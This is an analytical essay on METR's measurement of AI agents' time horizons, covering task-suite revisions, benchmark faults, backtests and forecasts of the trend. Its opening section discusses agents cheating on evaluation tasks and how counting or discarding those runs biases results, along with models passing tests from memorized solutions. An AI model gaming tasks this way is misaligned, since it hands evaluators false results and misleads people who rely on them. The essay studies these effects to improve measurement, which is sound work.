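Discarding runs with cheating is fair only if agents cheat equally often on tasks they could and couldn't have solved honestly. Suppose an agent could honestly succeed in 50 of 100 runs. It cheats in 5 of those 50, and in 30 of the 50 where honest work would have failed. That leaves 45 honest successes and 20 honest failures. Discarding the runs with cheating gives a success rate of 69%, although the agent would have succeeded in 50% of runs without cheating. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gives 45%, and counting it as success gives 80%. The standard rule comes closest here, but if the agent had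 cheated in 20 runs of each kind, discarding them would have given 50% and the standard rule 30%.

Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks from an agent's record, because a task drops out if the agent cheats in every run of it. METR reports that this left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of one person's work. The long tasks that remain may be easier or offer fewer opportunities to cheat. Either way, the result is no longer comparable with an older agent's horizon on the full suite. It would be fairer to recalculate the older agent's horizon on the same remaining tasks.

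METR's standard rule is the most useful one for people who will reject dishonest work, but the horizon it produces depends on both how capable a model is and how often it cheats. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If OpenAI trained the next model to cheat less without making it more capable, its horizon could rise well above 11.3 hours. That gain would happen only once, like a gain from training on a new subject, so a forecaster shouldn't project it forward.

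METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this judgment on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for assessing the risk from one model, but a forecaster can't cite the judgment as evidence that the trend continued, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it.

### What audits of other benchmarks found

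OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that faults are concentrated among the tasks agents still fail. The best score on the benchmark's 500 problems had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the instructions did not. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions not mentioned in the instructions.

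The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, or 16% of the full 500. The other 362 problems had at least one solution that passed the tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but OpenAI did not check whether those tests also accept wrong solutions. If the 82 faulty problems were truly impossible, they would account for about 86% of the failures of a model that scores 80.9%.

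Some models passed such problems anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found signs that all the frontier models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply a detail that the tests require but the instructions leave out. One model can therefore unfairly fail a faulty task that another passes from memory, so no single upper limit is right for both.

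OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers reviewed the same tasks separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI did not review the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

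The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of them rejected all solutions. Some broken tasks are too lenient, which partly explains the high score. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the most common problem the engineers named was tests that let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions. The 30% can't simply be used as φ in the curve above, because it combines faults that lower scores with faults that raise them.

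Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found even more errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. It had once known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. A June 12 update to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%. This is a share of the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of only the problems that models had failed.

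Epoch's list of changes also shows that it corrected or removed a smaller share of problems in the hardest tier (19 of 50, or 38%) than in the three easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%). Faults can cause most of an agent's failures on harder tasks even if those tasks don't contain more faults, as long as the agent solves most of the sound ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which suggests that the errors had lowered scores.

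None of these percentages applies to METR's suite. OpenAI says many of the faults in the two coding benchmarks arose because the problems came from open-source projects, where developers write tests to check one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution. METR had people attempt most of its tasks, and it removed or revised some flawed ones for TH1.1. But experts had vetted the other benchmarks too, and three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. METR's few long tasks may therefore still have faults, which could have made recent horizons either too short or too long.

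### Reviewing old and new agents alike

METR checks for cheating by flagging suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual inspection. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. METR says it sometimes also has to fix tasks while evaluating a new model. Both practices make the new model's result more accurate, but they can distort the trend if older agents keep scores from less careful checks or from the broken version of a task.

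Suppose two agents, released a year apart, each have five unearned passes and five unfair failures in 100 runs on tasks near their horizons. The errors cancel, so both success rates are right. If reviewers correct only the new agent's unfair failures, its success rate becomes five percentage points too high. With b = 0.6, that adds about a third of a doubling to its horizon, or more than a month of apparent progress at four months per doubling. If reviewers correct only its unearned passes, its horizon shrinks by about the same amount.

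To fix this, METR should review failures and successes with equal care for every agent on the trend line. It runs about a thousand attempts per agent, so it could draw a random sample of passes and failures at each task length and hide from the reviewers which agent produced them. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it could review every run. When reviewers find a fault, METR should rerun both old and new agents on the repaired task. If an old model is no longer available, METR can leave the task out of any comparison with that model.

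Random sampling matters because reviewers look hardest at results that surprise them, and those are mostly the results far from the trend line. When an agent scores far above the line, reviewers search its successes for cheating, and any they find lowers its horizon. If it scores far below, they search its failures for broken tasks, and correcting for those raises its horizon. Each correction may be justified, but similar errors remain in the results that nobody questioned. The published horizons then lie closer to the line than the agents' true horizons do, which makes the trend look more regular and easier to extrapolate than it is.

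## What happened to the trend when the tasks were changed

METR has revised its task suite twice since it published the trend, in January and November 2026. A released AI model does not get better or worse, so if its measured horizon changes on a new suite, the difference comes from the tasks, the software that runs them, or chance. As with errors in the human times, a revision changes the doubling time only if it shifts the horizons of weak and strong agents by different factors.

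### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or easy ways to cheat. All the added tasks come from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks after the original paper. Only 102 tasks, 45% of the new suite, are unchanged.

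METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running agents, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-measured 14 of its 33 agents. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The table shows the horizons of seven agents on both suites.

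| Agent | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | +0.2 |
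| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | +0.1 |

Both versions of GPT-4 fell, and all five later agents rose. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the seven pairs gives, with horizons in minutes,

log₂(TH1.1 horizon) = −1.53 + 1.26 · log₂(TH1 horizon)

On this line, a horizon of about an hour is the same on both suites, while shorter horizons become shorter on the new suite and longer ones become longer. One doubling on the old suite becomes 1.26 doublings on the new one, so the doubling time falls by a factor of 1.26. METR's own trend lines changed by about that much. The doubling time went from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

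Most of the steepening since 2023 comes from the oldest agents. When horizons are revised, the slope of a least-squares trend line changes by

Σ (mᵢ − m̄) · δᵢ / Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

where mᵢ is an agent's release date in months, m̄ is the average release date, and δᵢ is the change in the agent's horizon in doublings. The March version of GPT-4 came out 20 months before the average date of the seven agents and fell by 0.6 doublings. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so lowering an old point steepens the line just as raising a new one does. GPT-5 rose by the same amount but came out only 9 months after the average, so it has less than half the effect.

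The two versions of GPT-4 together account for 73% of the steepening, GPT-5 for 14%, and the other four agents for the rest. The doubling time fitted to these seven agents alone falls from 5.7 months to 4.5, close to the fall from 5.4 to 4.3 in METR's fits to its frontier agents.

Revising the task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 hardly changed the growth measured in 2025, when the time horizon rose roughly fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Between GPT-4's release and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 6.8 months on TH1 but every 5.6 months on TH1.1. Progress before 2025 therefore looks faster on the new suite, and the acceleration in 2025 looks smaller.

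Some readers took the update as evidence of a speed-up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* concluded that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and that the new estimates confirmed this previously speculative speed-up. But the old suite's doubling time of 109 days already meant tenfold growth a year, and the new suite's 89 days would mean 17-fold growth. Because the two suites share most of their tasks and were used to test many of the same agents, the second result adds less support for the speed-up than a fresh set of tasks would. The post acknowledges that METR's choice of tasks could be responsible for the faster pace.

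### Why the full series did not move

The doubling time for the whole series since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this does little to confirm the long-run trend because the revision could hardly have changed it. METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the points with the most influence on the slope were fixed. GPT-4 lies near the average date of the longer series, so lowering its value barely changes the slope. Applied to the seven models in the table plus the three early ones, the formula above gives a change of only about 3% in the slope.

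The revision lowered the middle of the trend relative to its ends, and METR reports that a straight line now fits slightly worse. If the horizons of the three earliest models had also fallen by 0.9 doublings, the average drop for the two versions of GPT-4, the doubling time since 2019 would be roughly 180 days. A drop that large is unlikely for GPT-2, because its two-second horizon depends on the single-step tasks, and METR added none of these. It is harder to rule out for GPT-3.5, which is much closer to GPT-4 in ability.

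A forecaster therefore can't cite the unchanged 196 days as a second measurement of the long-run rate. It is largely the first measurement again.

### How much of the change came from the software

METR ran three agents on both task suites in both Vivaria and Inspect, so the effect of the tasks can be separated from that of the software. The last column shows how many times the time horizon doubled between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and o3, which it released 11 months later.

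| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Doublings from GPT-4o to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, Vivaria | 9.2 minutes | 56 minutes | 94 minutes | 3.4 |
| TH1, Inspect | 6.0 minutes | 59 minutes | 78 minutes | 3.7 |
| TH1.1, Vivaria | 6 minutes | 56 minutes | 116 minutes | 4.3 |
| TH1.1, Inspect | 5 minutes | 57 minutes | 119 minutes | 4.6 |

Changing the tasks adds about 0.9 doublings to the growth between these two models with either program, while changing the program adds about 0.3 on either task suite. The tasks therefore explain roughly three quarters of the extra growth, which fits METR's view that the program had a relatively small effect.

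For other pairs of models, the software matters more. On the old tasks, the move to Inspect cut GPT-4o's horizon by 35% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 7%. This alone shortens the doubling time between the two from 113 days to 102. On the new tasks it is 93 days, so about half of the extra growth comes from the software. (GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks is a rounded figure, so the split is approximate.)

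Inspect does not consistently favor newer models. On the old tasks, it raised the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) from 122 to 164 minutes but lowered that of the slightly newer Opus 4.5. METR compared scores task by task for five models and found statistically significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, helped them perform somewhat better.

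METR ran the March version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI retired the model, so the 35% drop in its horizon must come from the tasks or from chance, not from the choice of software. For the trend since 2024, the choice of software is a further source of error in the growth rate that resampling the tasks does not reveal.

### How strong the test is

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. It is only two days above the lower limit. The new time horizon for the November version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, which is below the lower limit of its old interval, 4.0 minutes.

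These intervals also make the agreement look better than it is. They show how much a result would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and, as METR notes, TH1 and TH1.1 have many tasks in common. Shared tasks push both results in the same direction, so the two suites should agree more closely than the intervals suggest. For an average over n₁ tasks in one suite and n₂ in the other, with s tasks in both, chance produces a typical difference of

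√(1 + n₁/n₂ − 2s/n₂)

times the standard error of the first result. With no shared tasks, that is 1.3 standard errors for suites of 170 and 228 tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 tasks from TH1, which reduces the typical difference to 0.6. If the 53 changed tasks count as new ones, it is 0.9.

When the tasks changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 moved by about 1.9 standard errors of the old estimate, two to three times the typical difference from chance alone. This calculation is rough because it treats all tasks as equally informative and ignores differences between the two sets of frontier models. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the change, even though the change looks unremarkable against METR's intervals.

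METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite an improvement that justifies slightly changing what the suite measures.

The first table suggests that the suite's short tasks became harder for AI and its long tasks easier, compared with earlier tasks of the same length. That would shorten the time horizons of weak agents and lengthen those of strong ones. Difficulty for AI would also rise less with each doubling of task length, so the same improvement in ability would extend the time horizon by more doublings. A factor of 1.26 means that each doubling adds about a fifth less difficulty than before.

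Repairs to faulty tasks may have contributed. Fixing a task that rejects correct work raises the scores of agents that can do the work, which are mostly the strong ones. Closing a scoring loophole lowers the scores of agents that passed only by exploiting it.

METR has published the data for both suites, so an analyst could measure each effect separately. They could first calculate horizons from the 102 unchanged tasks alone, where only the software and random variation between runs could cause a difference. Adding the changed tasks, and then the new ones, would show which group makes the trend steeper. The faster growth rate is probably more accurate if the repairs explain most of the increase. If the new tasks explain most of it, neither rate is more correct, because each describes a different mix of tasks.

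### From TH1.1 to TH2

The January revision mostly added tasks of the same kind. TH2 switched to much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, just as the strongest agents arrived.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued, citing figures from The Information, a technology news site. Time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

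Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months represents faster growth depends on the earlier figure used for comparison. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which would make the new figure a slight acceleration. But METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, which would mean growth has nearly doubled in speed. Compared with TH1.1's estimate of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024, growth has slowed. Determining whether the pace changed would require fitting trends to the same agents over the same period on both suites.

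Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on a different suite, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in seven months, or once every 4.0 months. This doubling time depends on the assumption that an agent would have the same horizon on both suites.

The January revision shows that this assumption can fail. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks. If TH2 raises horizons by the same percentage, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours correspond to 26 hours on the old suite, and the doubling time is 6.3 months. If TH2 lowers horizons by 35%, as TH1.1 did for the March version of GPT-4, the 40 hours correspond to 62 hours, and the doubling time is 3.0 months. The doubling time could therefore be anywhere from that of the fastest recent trend to almost the old seven months, even though GPT-6 Astra's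 abilities are the same in each case.

Horizons on TH2 could shift in either direction. Open-ended tasks may be harder for AI than well-specified tasks of the same length, as METR's tests of judgment suggest, and this would lower horizons. Overestimating how long the new tasks take people would raise them, most of all for the newest agents.

Sets of tasks can differ much more than TH1 and TH1.1 do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A success curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks and a slope b of 0.6 would succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks.

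Success rates also vary with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If METR replaced its tasks with ones like OpenAI's and plotted the results on the same chart, the frontier horizon would appear to fall from 40 hours to about two. With a larger share of monitoring tasks, it would appear to rise sharply. Changes this large would be obvious, but a gradual shift in the mix of tasks could be mistaken for faster or slower progress.

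Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons when suites add longer tasks, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. For TH2, the most useful plot would show how several agents' success rates change from 30 hours, where TH1.1 ended, to the longest new tasks. If success falls with each doubling of task length as it does on shorter tasks, the new hours are comparable with the old ones. If it barely falls, agents' horizons can double several times with little improvement in ability, as they did between 2 and 30 minutes.

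### How to link two suites

Horizons from two suites can't show how much agents have improved unless something links the suites, such as an agent that attempts both. Suppose older agents attempted only the old suite, and the best of them has a horizon of 8 hours. Newer agents attempted only the new suite, and the best of them has a horizon of 32 hours. The recorded growth is two doublings. Suppose an agent then attempts both suites and succeeds on 60% of the old 16-hour tasks but only 40% of the new 16-hour tasks. The new tasks are harder for AI by 0.81 in log-odds, which equals 1.35 doublings if b is 0.6 log-odds per doubling. The best newer agent would therefore have had a horizon of about 82 hours on the old suite, so the true growth is 3.35 doublings.

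One shared agent shows only whether horizons shift at its own level of ability. If METR had re-measured only Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.1, its 7% rise would have made the two suites look interchangeable. The steepening appears only in a comparison of weak and strong agents. With several shared agents, one can estimate both numbers in

log₂(new horizon) = v + w · log₂(old horizon)

Here v shifts all horizons by the same factor, and w stretches the growth between them, which divides the doubling time by w.

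Even a link based on several agents may not hold outside the range it was fitted to. For TH1 and TH1.1, w is 1.26 with all seven agents but 1.03 with only the five from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest agent, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite. The seven-agent line converts this to 439 minutes on the new suite, more than a third above the 320 minutes METR measured.

The best agents for linking TH1.1 to TH2 are therefore those that pass some of the long tasks in both suites and fail others. With b = 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 26% of 40-hour tasks and 10% of 160-hour tasks, while an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 4% and 1%. METR runs each task six times, so on 20 tasks of 160 hours the stronger agent would succeed about 12 times and the weaker one only once or twice. Claude Opus 4.6 would be useful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less so, and GPT-4 hardly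 at all. Claude Opus 4.5, with its five-hour horizon, could help show whether the link changes the trend's growth rate or only shifts the trend up or down.

Shared tasks can link suites even when older models are no longer available. In Fithian's model, adding the same amount, in the same units, to every agent's ability and every task's difficulty leaves all the predicted success rates unchanged, so results from one suite don't determine a zero point. Tasks that appear in both suites and keep the same difficulty give both suites the same zero point. The analyst can then estimate all agents and tasks together and obtain each agent's success curve for the full set of tasks.

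This works only if the tasks are the same. A new scoring rule or clearer instructions can change a task's difficulty, so METR would have to run older agents on it again. If only the time a task takes humans is revised, METR can recalculate all the horizons without new runs, because the agents' successes and failures stay the same. The shared tasks must also include some that the newest agents fail.

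Finally, both suites need the same rule for measuring task length. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If METR counted failures only in the new suite, and agents' horizons rose by the same percentage, the change of rule would add 0.36 to 0.56 doublings, a fifth to a third of the recorded growth between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Running the same agents on both suites would reveal the jump, but not whether it came from the rule or from easier tasks. Timing some tasks under both rules would distinguish the two causes.

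Linking an old task suite to a new one requires agents that have been run on both, but AI companies retire their models. In January, METR could not re-measure some of its 33 agents because they were no longer available. It could reduce this problem by including models that anyone can download, since it could still run them, with the same software as the newest agents, when it next replaces its tasks. METR's update log lists several such models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. They don't need to be at the frontier to link the suites, as long as they pass some tasks and fail others in both.

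## Testing an old fit on newer agents

Linking the task suites makes past horizons comparable but doesn't show whether a line through them predicts the horizons of later agents. A backtest checks this by fitting the line only to agents released before a chosen date, extending it to the release dates of later agents, and comparing the predicted horizons with the ones METR measured.

People often defend the trend by noting how closely the data follow a straight line. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of horizons that the line accounts for. But R² is high for almost any series that rises through many doublings, even if its growth rate has changed. Suppose METR measures one agent every six months for six years, without error, and horizons double every 7 months for the first five years and every 3.5 months in the sixth. A straight line through all 13 agents has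 an R² of 0.99 and a doubling time of 6.4 months. If the faster growth continues for another year, the line's prediction for the end of that year is too low by a factor of six.

A high R² is also weak evidence for which curve to extend. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for AI models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential trend had an R² of 0.87 and a hyperbolic one 0.82. The two fit past data about equally well, but only the hyperbola reaches infinity on a specific date. Resampling the data moved that date a lot, which is one reason *Think Fast* prefers the exponential. R² is more useful for ruling out curves that fit poorly, such as the linear trend, which had an R² of only 0.46.

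### A backtest by hand

The horizons METR published in January 2026 are enough for a small backtest on four agents that were at the frontier when they came out.

| Agent | Days after GPT-4's release | 50% horizon | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 minutes | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |

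Let x be the number of days and y the logarithm. Their averages are x̄ = 588.5 and ȳ = 5.59, and the slope of the least-squares line is

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 3,119 / 475,865 = 0.00655 doublings per day

This is one doubling about every 153 days, or five months. The full line is

log₂(horizon in minutes) = 1.74 + x/152.6

Putting in the release dates of three later agents gives the predictions below.

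| Agent | Days | Predicted | Measured | 95% interval | Measured minus predicted, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 4.9 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,059 | 6.8 hours | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 1,120 | 9.0 hours | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | at least 0.8 |

All three predictions lie within METR's intervals, though the last is inside by only half an hour. The line predicted too short a horizon each time, but the misses are not independent, because the agents attempted the same long tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, the estimated horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos are both too long.

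The prediction is uncertain too. For a new agent at date x, its standard error is

σ · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where n is the number of agents behind the line and σ is their typical scatter around it. The four agents scatter by 0.42 doublings, which gives a standard error of 0.55 for Opus 4.6. With only four points and two fitted numbers, a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from 1.3 to 35 hours. Any measurement in that range would have been compatible with the line, so the test was easy to pass. The R² of the same four points is 0.98.

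GPT-4 is the only one of the four from before 2025, so it largely determines the slope. If its time horizon were at the lower end of its interval (1.6 minutes), the doubling time would be 126 days and the prediction for Opus 4.6 would be 8.9 hours. At the upper end (6.9 minutes), the doubling time would be 187 days and the prediction 5.4 hours.

The example also mixes horizons from before and after METR's March 2026 correction. The uncorrected value for Opus 4.6 was probably about 14.5 hours, and comparing that with the uncorrected line raises the miss from 0.8 to 1.1 doublings.

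Nobody could have made these predictions in the autumn of 2025, because METR had not yet released TH1.1. On the original suite, the four horizons were 5.4, 56, 94 and 138 minutes. A line through those values doubles every 191 days and predicts 3.1 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR then measured at 4.8 hours. This prediction is off by 0.6 doublings, compared with 0.1 using TH1.1, so much of the first prediction's accuracy comes from the later change of tasks.

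### Where the line should start

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come from trend lines that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, these doubling times give a horizon of one working month in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027, respectively. The three lines are fitted to some of the same recent agents, so they are not independent estimates.

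Starting the fit later gives a more current but noisier rate. If agents come out at a steady pace, halving the period halves both the number of agents and the spread of their dates, which makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the fit from 2023, but no interval for the fit from 2024.

A backtest can compare fits with different starting dates. Without GPT-4, the example has three agents released within six months. Their horizons double every 95 days, and a line fitted to them predicts 8.4 hours for Opus 4.5, 14 hours for Opus 4.6 and 22 hours for Mythos. It overestimates Opus 4.5 by 0.7 doublings and Opus 4.6 by 0.3. The line that includes GPT-4 is closer for Opus 4.5, but this one is closer for Opus 4.6 and fits the lower bound for Mythos better.

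The two lines soon diverge. For an agent released in early September 2026, as GPT-6 Astra was, the longer line predicts a time horizon of 18 hours and the shorter one predicts 66 hours. The working week that Faisal reported for Astra falls between these predictions, although METR measured it on TH2.

One comparison of this kind can't settle which starting date is better. A forecaster could choose a rule, such as always using the previous two years of data, apply it at many past dates, and average the errors. The rule has to be the same at every date, because picking the window that best fits the newest agent uses that agent to make the prediction it is supposed to test.

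### Testing for a break

A break is a date at which the trend jumps or its growth rate changes. To allow for one, an analyst adds two terms to the trend line:

log₂(horizon) = c + r·m + u·D + s·(m − m₀)·D

m is the number of months since the starting date, m₀ is the date of the break, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The growth rate is r doublings per month before the break and r + s after it, and u is a one-time jump. A jump raises all later agents above the old line by the same factor, whereas a change in the growth rate makes the gap widen over time. The misses in the worked example (0.1, 0.8 and at least 0.8 doublings) fit either a jump or a change in the growth rate.

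Choosing the break date m₀ after looking at the data makes a false break more likely. If an analyst tries 12 dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% when the tests are independent. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%. To correct for the search, the analyst can simulate many sets of horizons with the same dates and scatter but no break, search each set in the same way, and count how often the largest break found is at least as large as the one in the real data.

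Another approach is to date the break by an outside event. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *The Customer Is the Builder* when they studied how many new packages programmers publish on four software registries. They set the break at February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and then moved it month by month from August 2024 to August 2025. Growth increased whichever month they used. But the best-fitting month was August 2024 for one registry, May 2025 for another, and August 2025 for the other two. Three of these four months are at the edge of the search range, so the data can show that growth increased but not when.

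METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a date, October 2025, at which to test whether the horizon trend changed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since then as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks. The post says that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could also explain the results for public models, and that only the results for Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this, since METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

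METR's horizons allow a rough check for a twofold acceleration, with its start fixed at October 2025. On TH1.1, the horizon grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 83 days. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 16 hours, or about 47 hours if the rate had doubled in October. The measured horizon of 12 hours is much closer to the first figure, but METR's interval includes both. Horizons of public models therefore don't support a twofold acceleration, but they can't rule it out.

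Forecasters can also predict a break in the trend before it happens. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The prediction includes a direction and a cause, but it would be hard to disprove because it covers two years and doesn't specify how much growth would slow. A prediction that the doubling time for agents released in 2027 would be above five months, for example, would be testable.

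### Which agents count

METR fits its trend line to agents that set a record when they came out. Each measured horizon contains some error, so an agent with a lucky result is more likely to be included, while a slightly better agent with an unlucky result can be left out.

Suppose four equally capable agents come out in the same quarter, and METR's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest of the four results will on average be 0.5 doublings too high, while a single agent's result would have no such bias. If the number of agents rises from one to four per quarter over three years, and horizons really double every 5 months, a line fitted to the record results will give a doubling time of 4.7 months. The bias grows if measurements become noisier near the ceiling.

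Selecting only record-setting agents also affects the backtest. If the comparison includes only later agents with unusually high results, even a correct line will tend to be too low for them. In the worked example the effect is small. Adding Claude Opus 4, which came out after o3 but had a shorter horizon, changes the doubling time from 153 to 155 days and the prediction for Opus 4.6 from 6.8 to 6.3 hours.

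METR's choice of which agents to measure also matters. On its web page of current values, METR warns that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. If it is more likely to skip agents that look unimpressive, the chart will omit some results that would have made the trend look slower. A fairer rule would select agents without using their horizons, for example by taking each company's flagship model.

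### Forecasts made in advance

Kwa and colleagues made the earliest forecast that can be tested against later agents. Their trend line reaches one working month in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days, which implies a time horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 came out that month, and even the lower limit of METR's interval for it is twice as long, so the original line was clearly too low within a year of publication.

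Shortly before that result, in METR's January 2026 note, Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projected date for a one-month time horizon, which he now put at 2030. He said his team had too little data for some secondary analyses because building and timing tasks is expensive, and they had done only as much as the main result required.

Kwa wrote that the uncertainty would be very large without the single-step tasks that give the oldest models their horizons, but that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3. Measured from GPT-2 to o3, those two values give doubling times of 5.4 and 6.7 months. The difference is modest for a sixfold change in one point, and a line through all the models would move less. But a data point from 2019 can't show whether growth has sped up since 2024. Even if horizons went back to doubling every seven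 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach one month in spring 2028, a year or more before the original forecast.

Malo and colleagues ran a similar check on the TH1.1 data. They fitted a trend to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the next eight frontier models. All eight were above the trend line, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, or 1.8 doublings. Selecting frontier models could explain part of this, but probably not most of it. The misses are larger than in the worked example because the fit excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5, which raised the growth rate. Malo and colleagues warn that changes in the task mix may have affected the result, and that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

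They also extended two trend lines forward. The line from 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, reaches a time horizon of one working week around December 2026, and the slower line from 2019 reaches it in November 2027. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is comparable, the model arrived slightly ahead of the faster line and more than a year ahead of the slower one.

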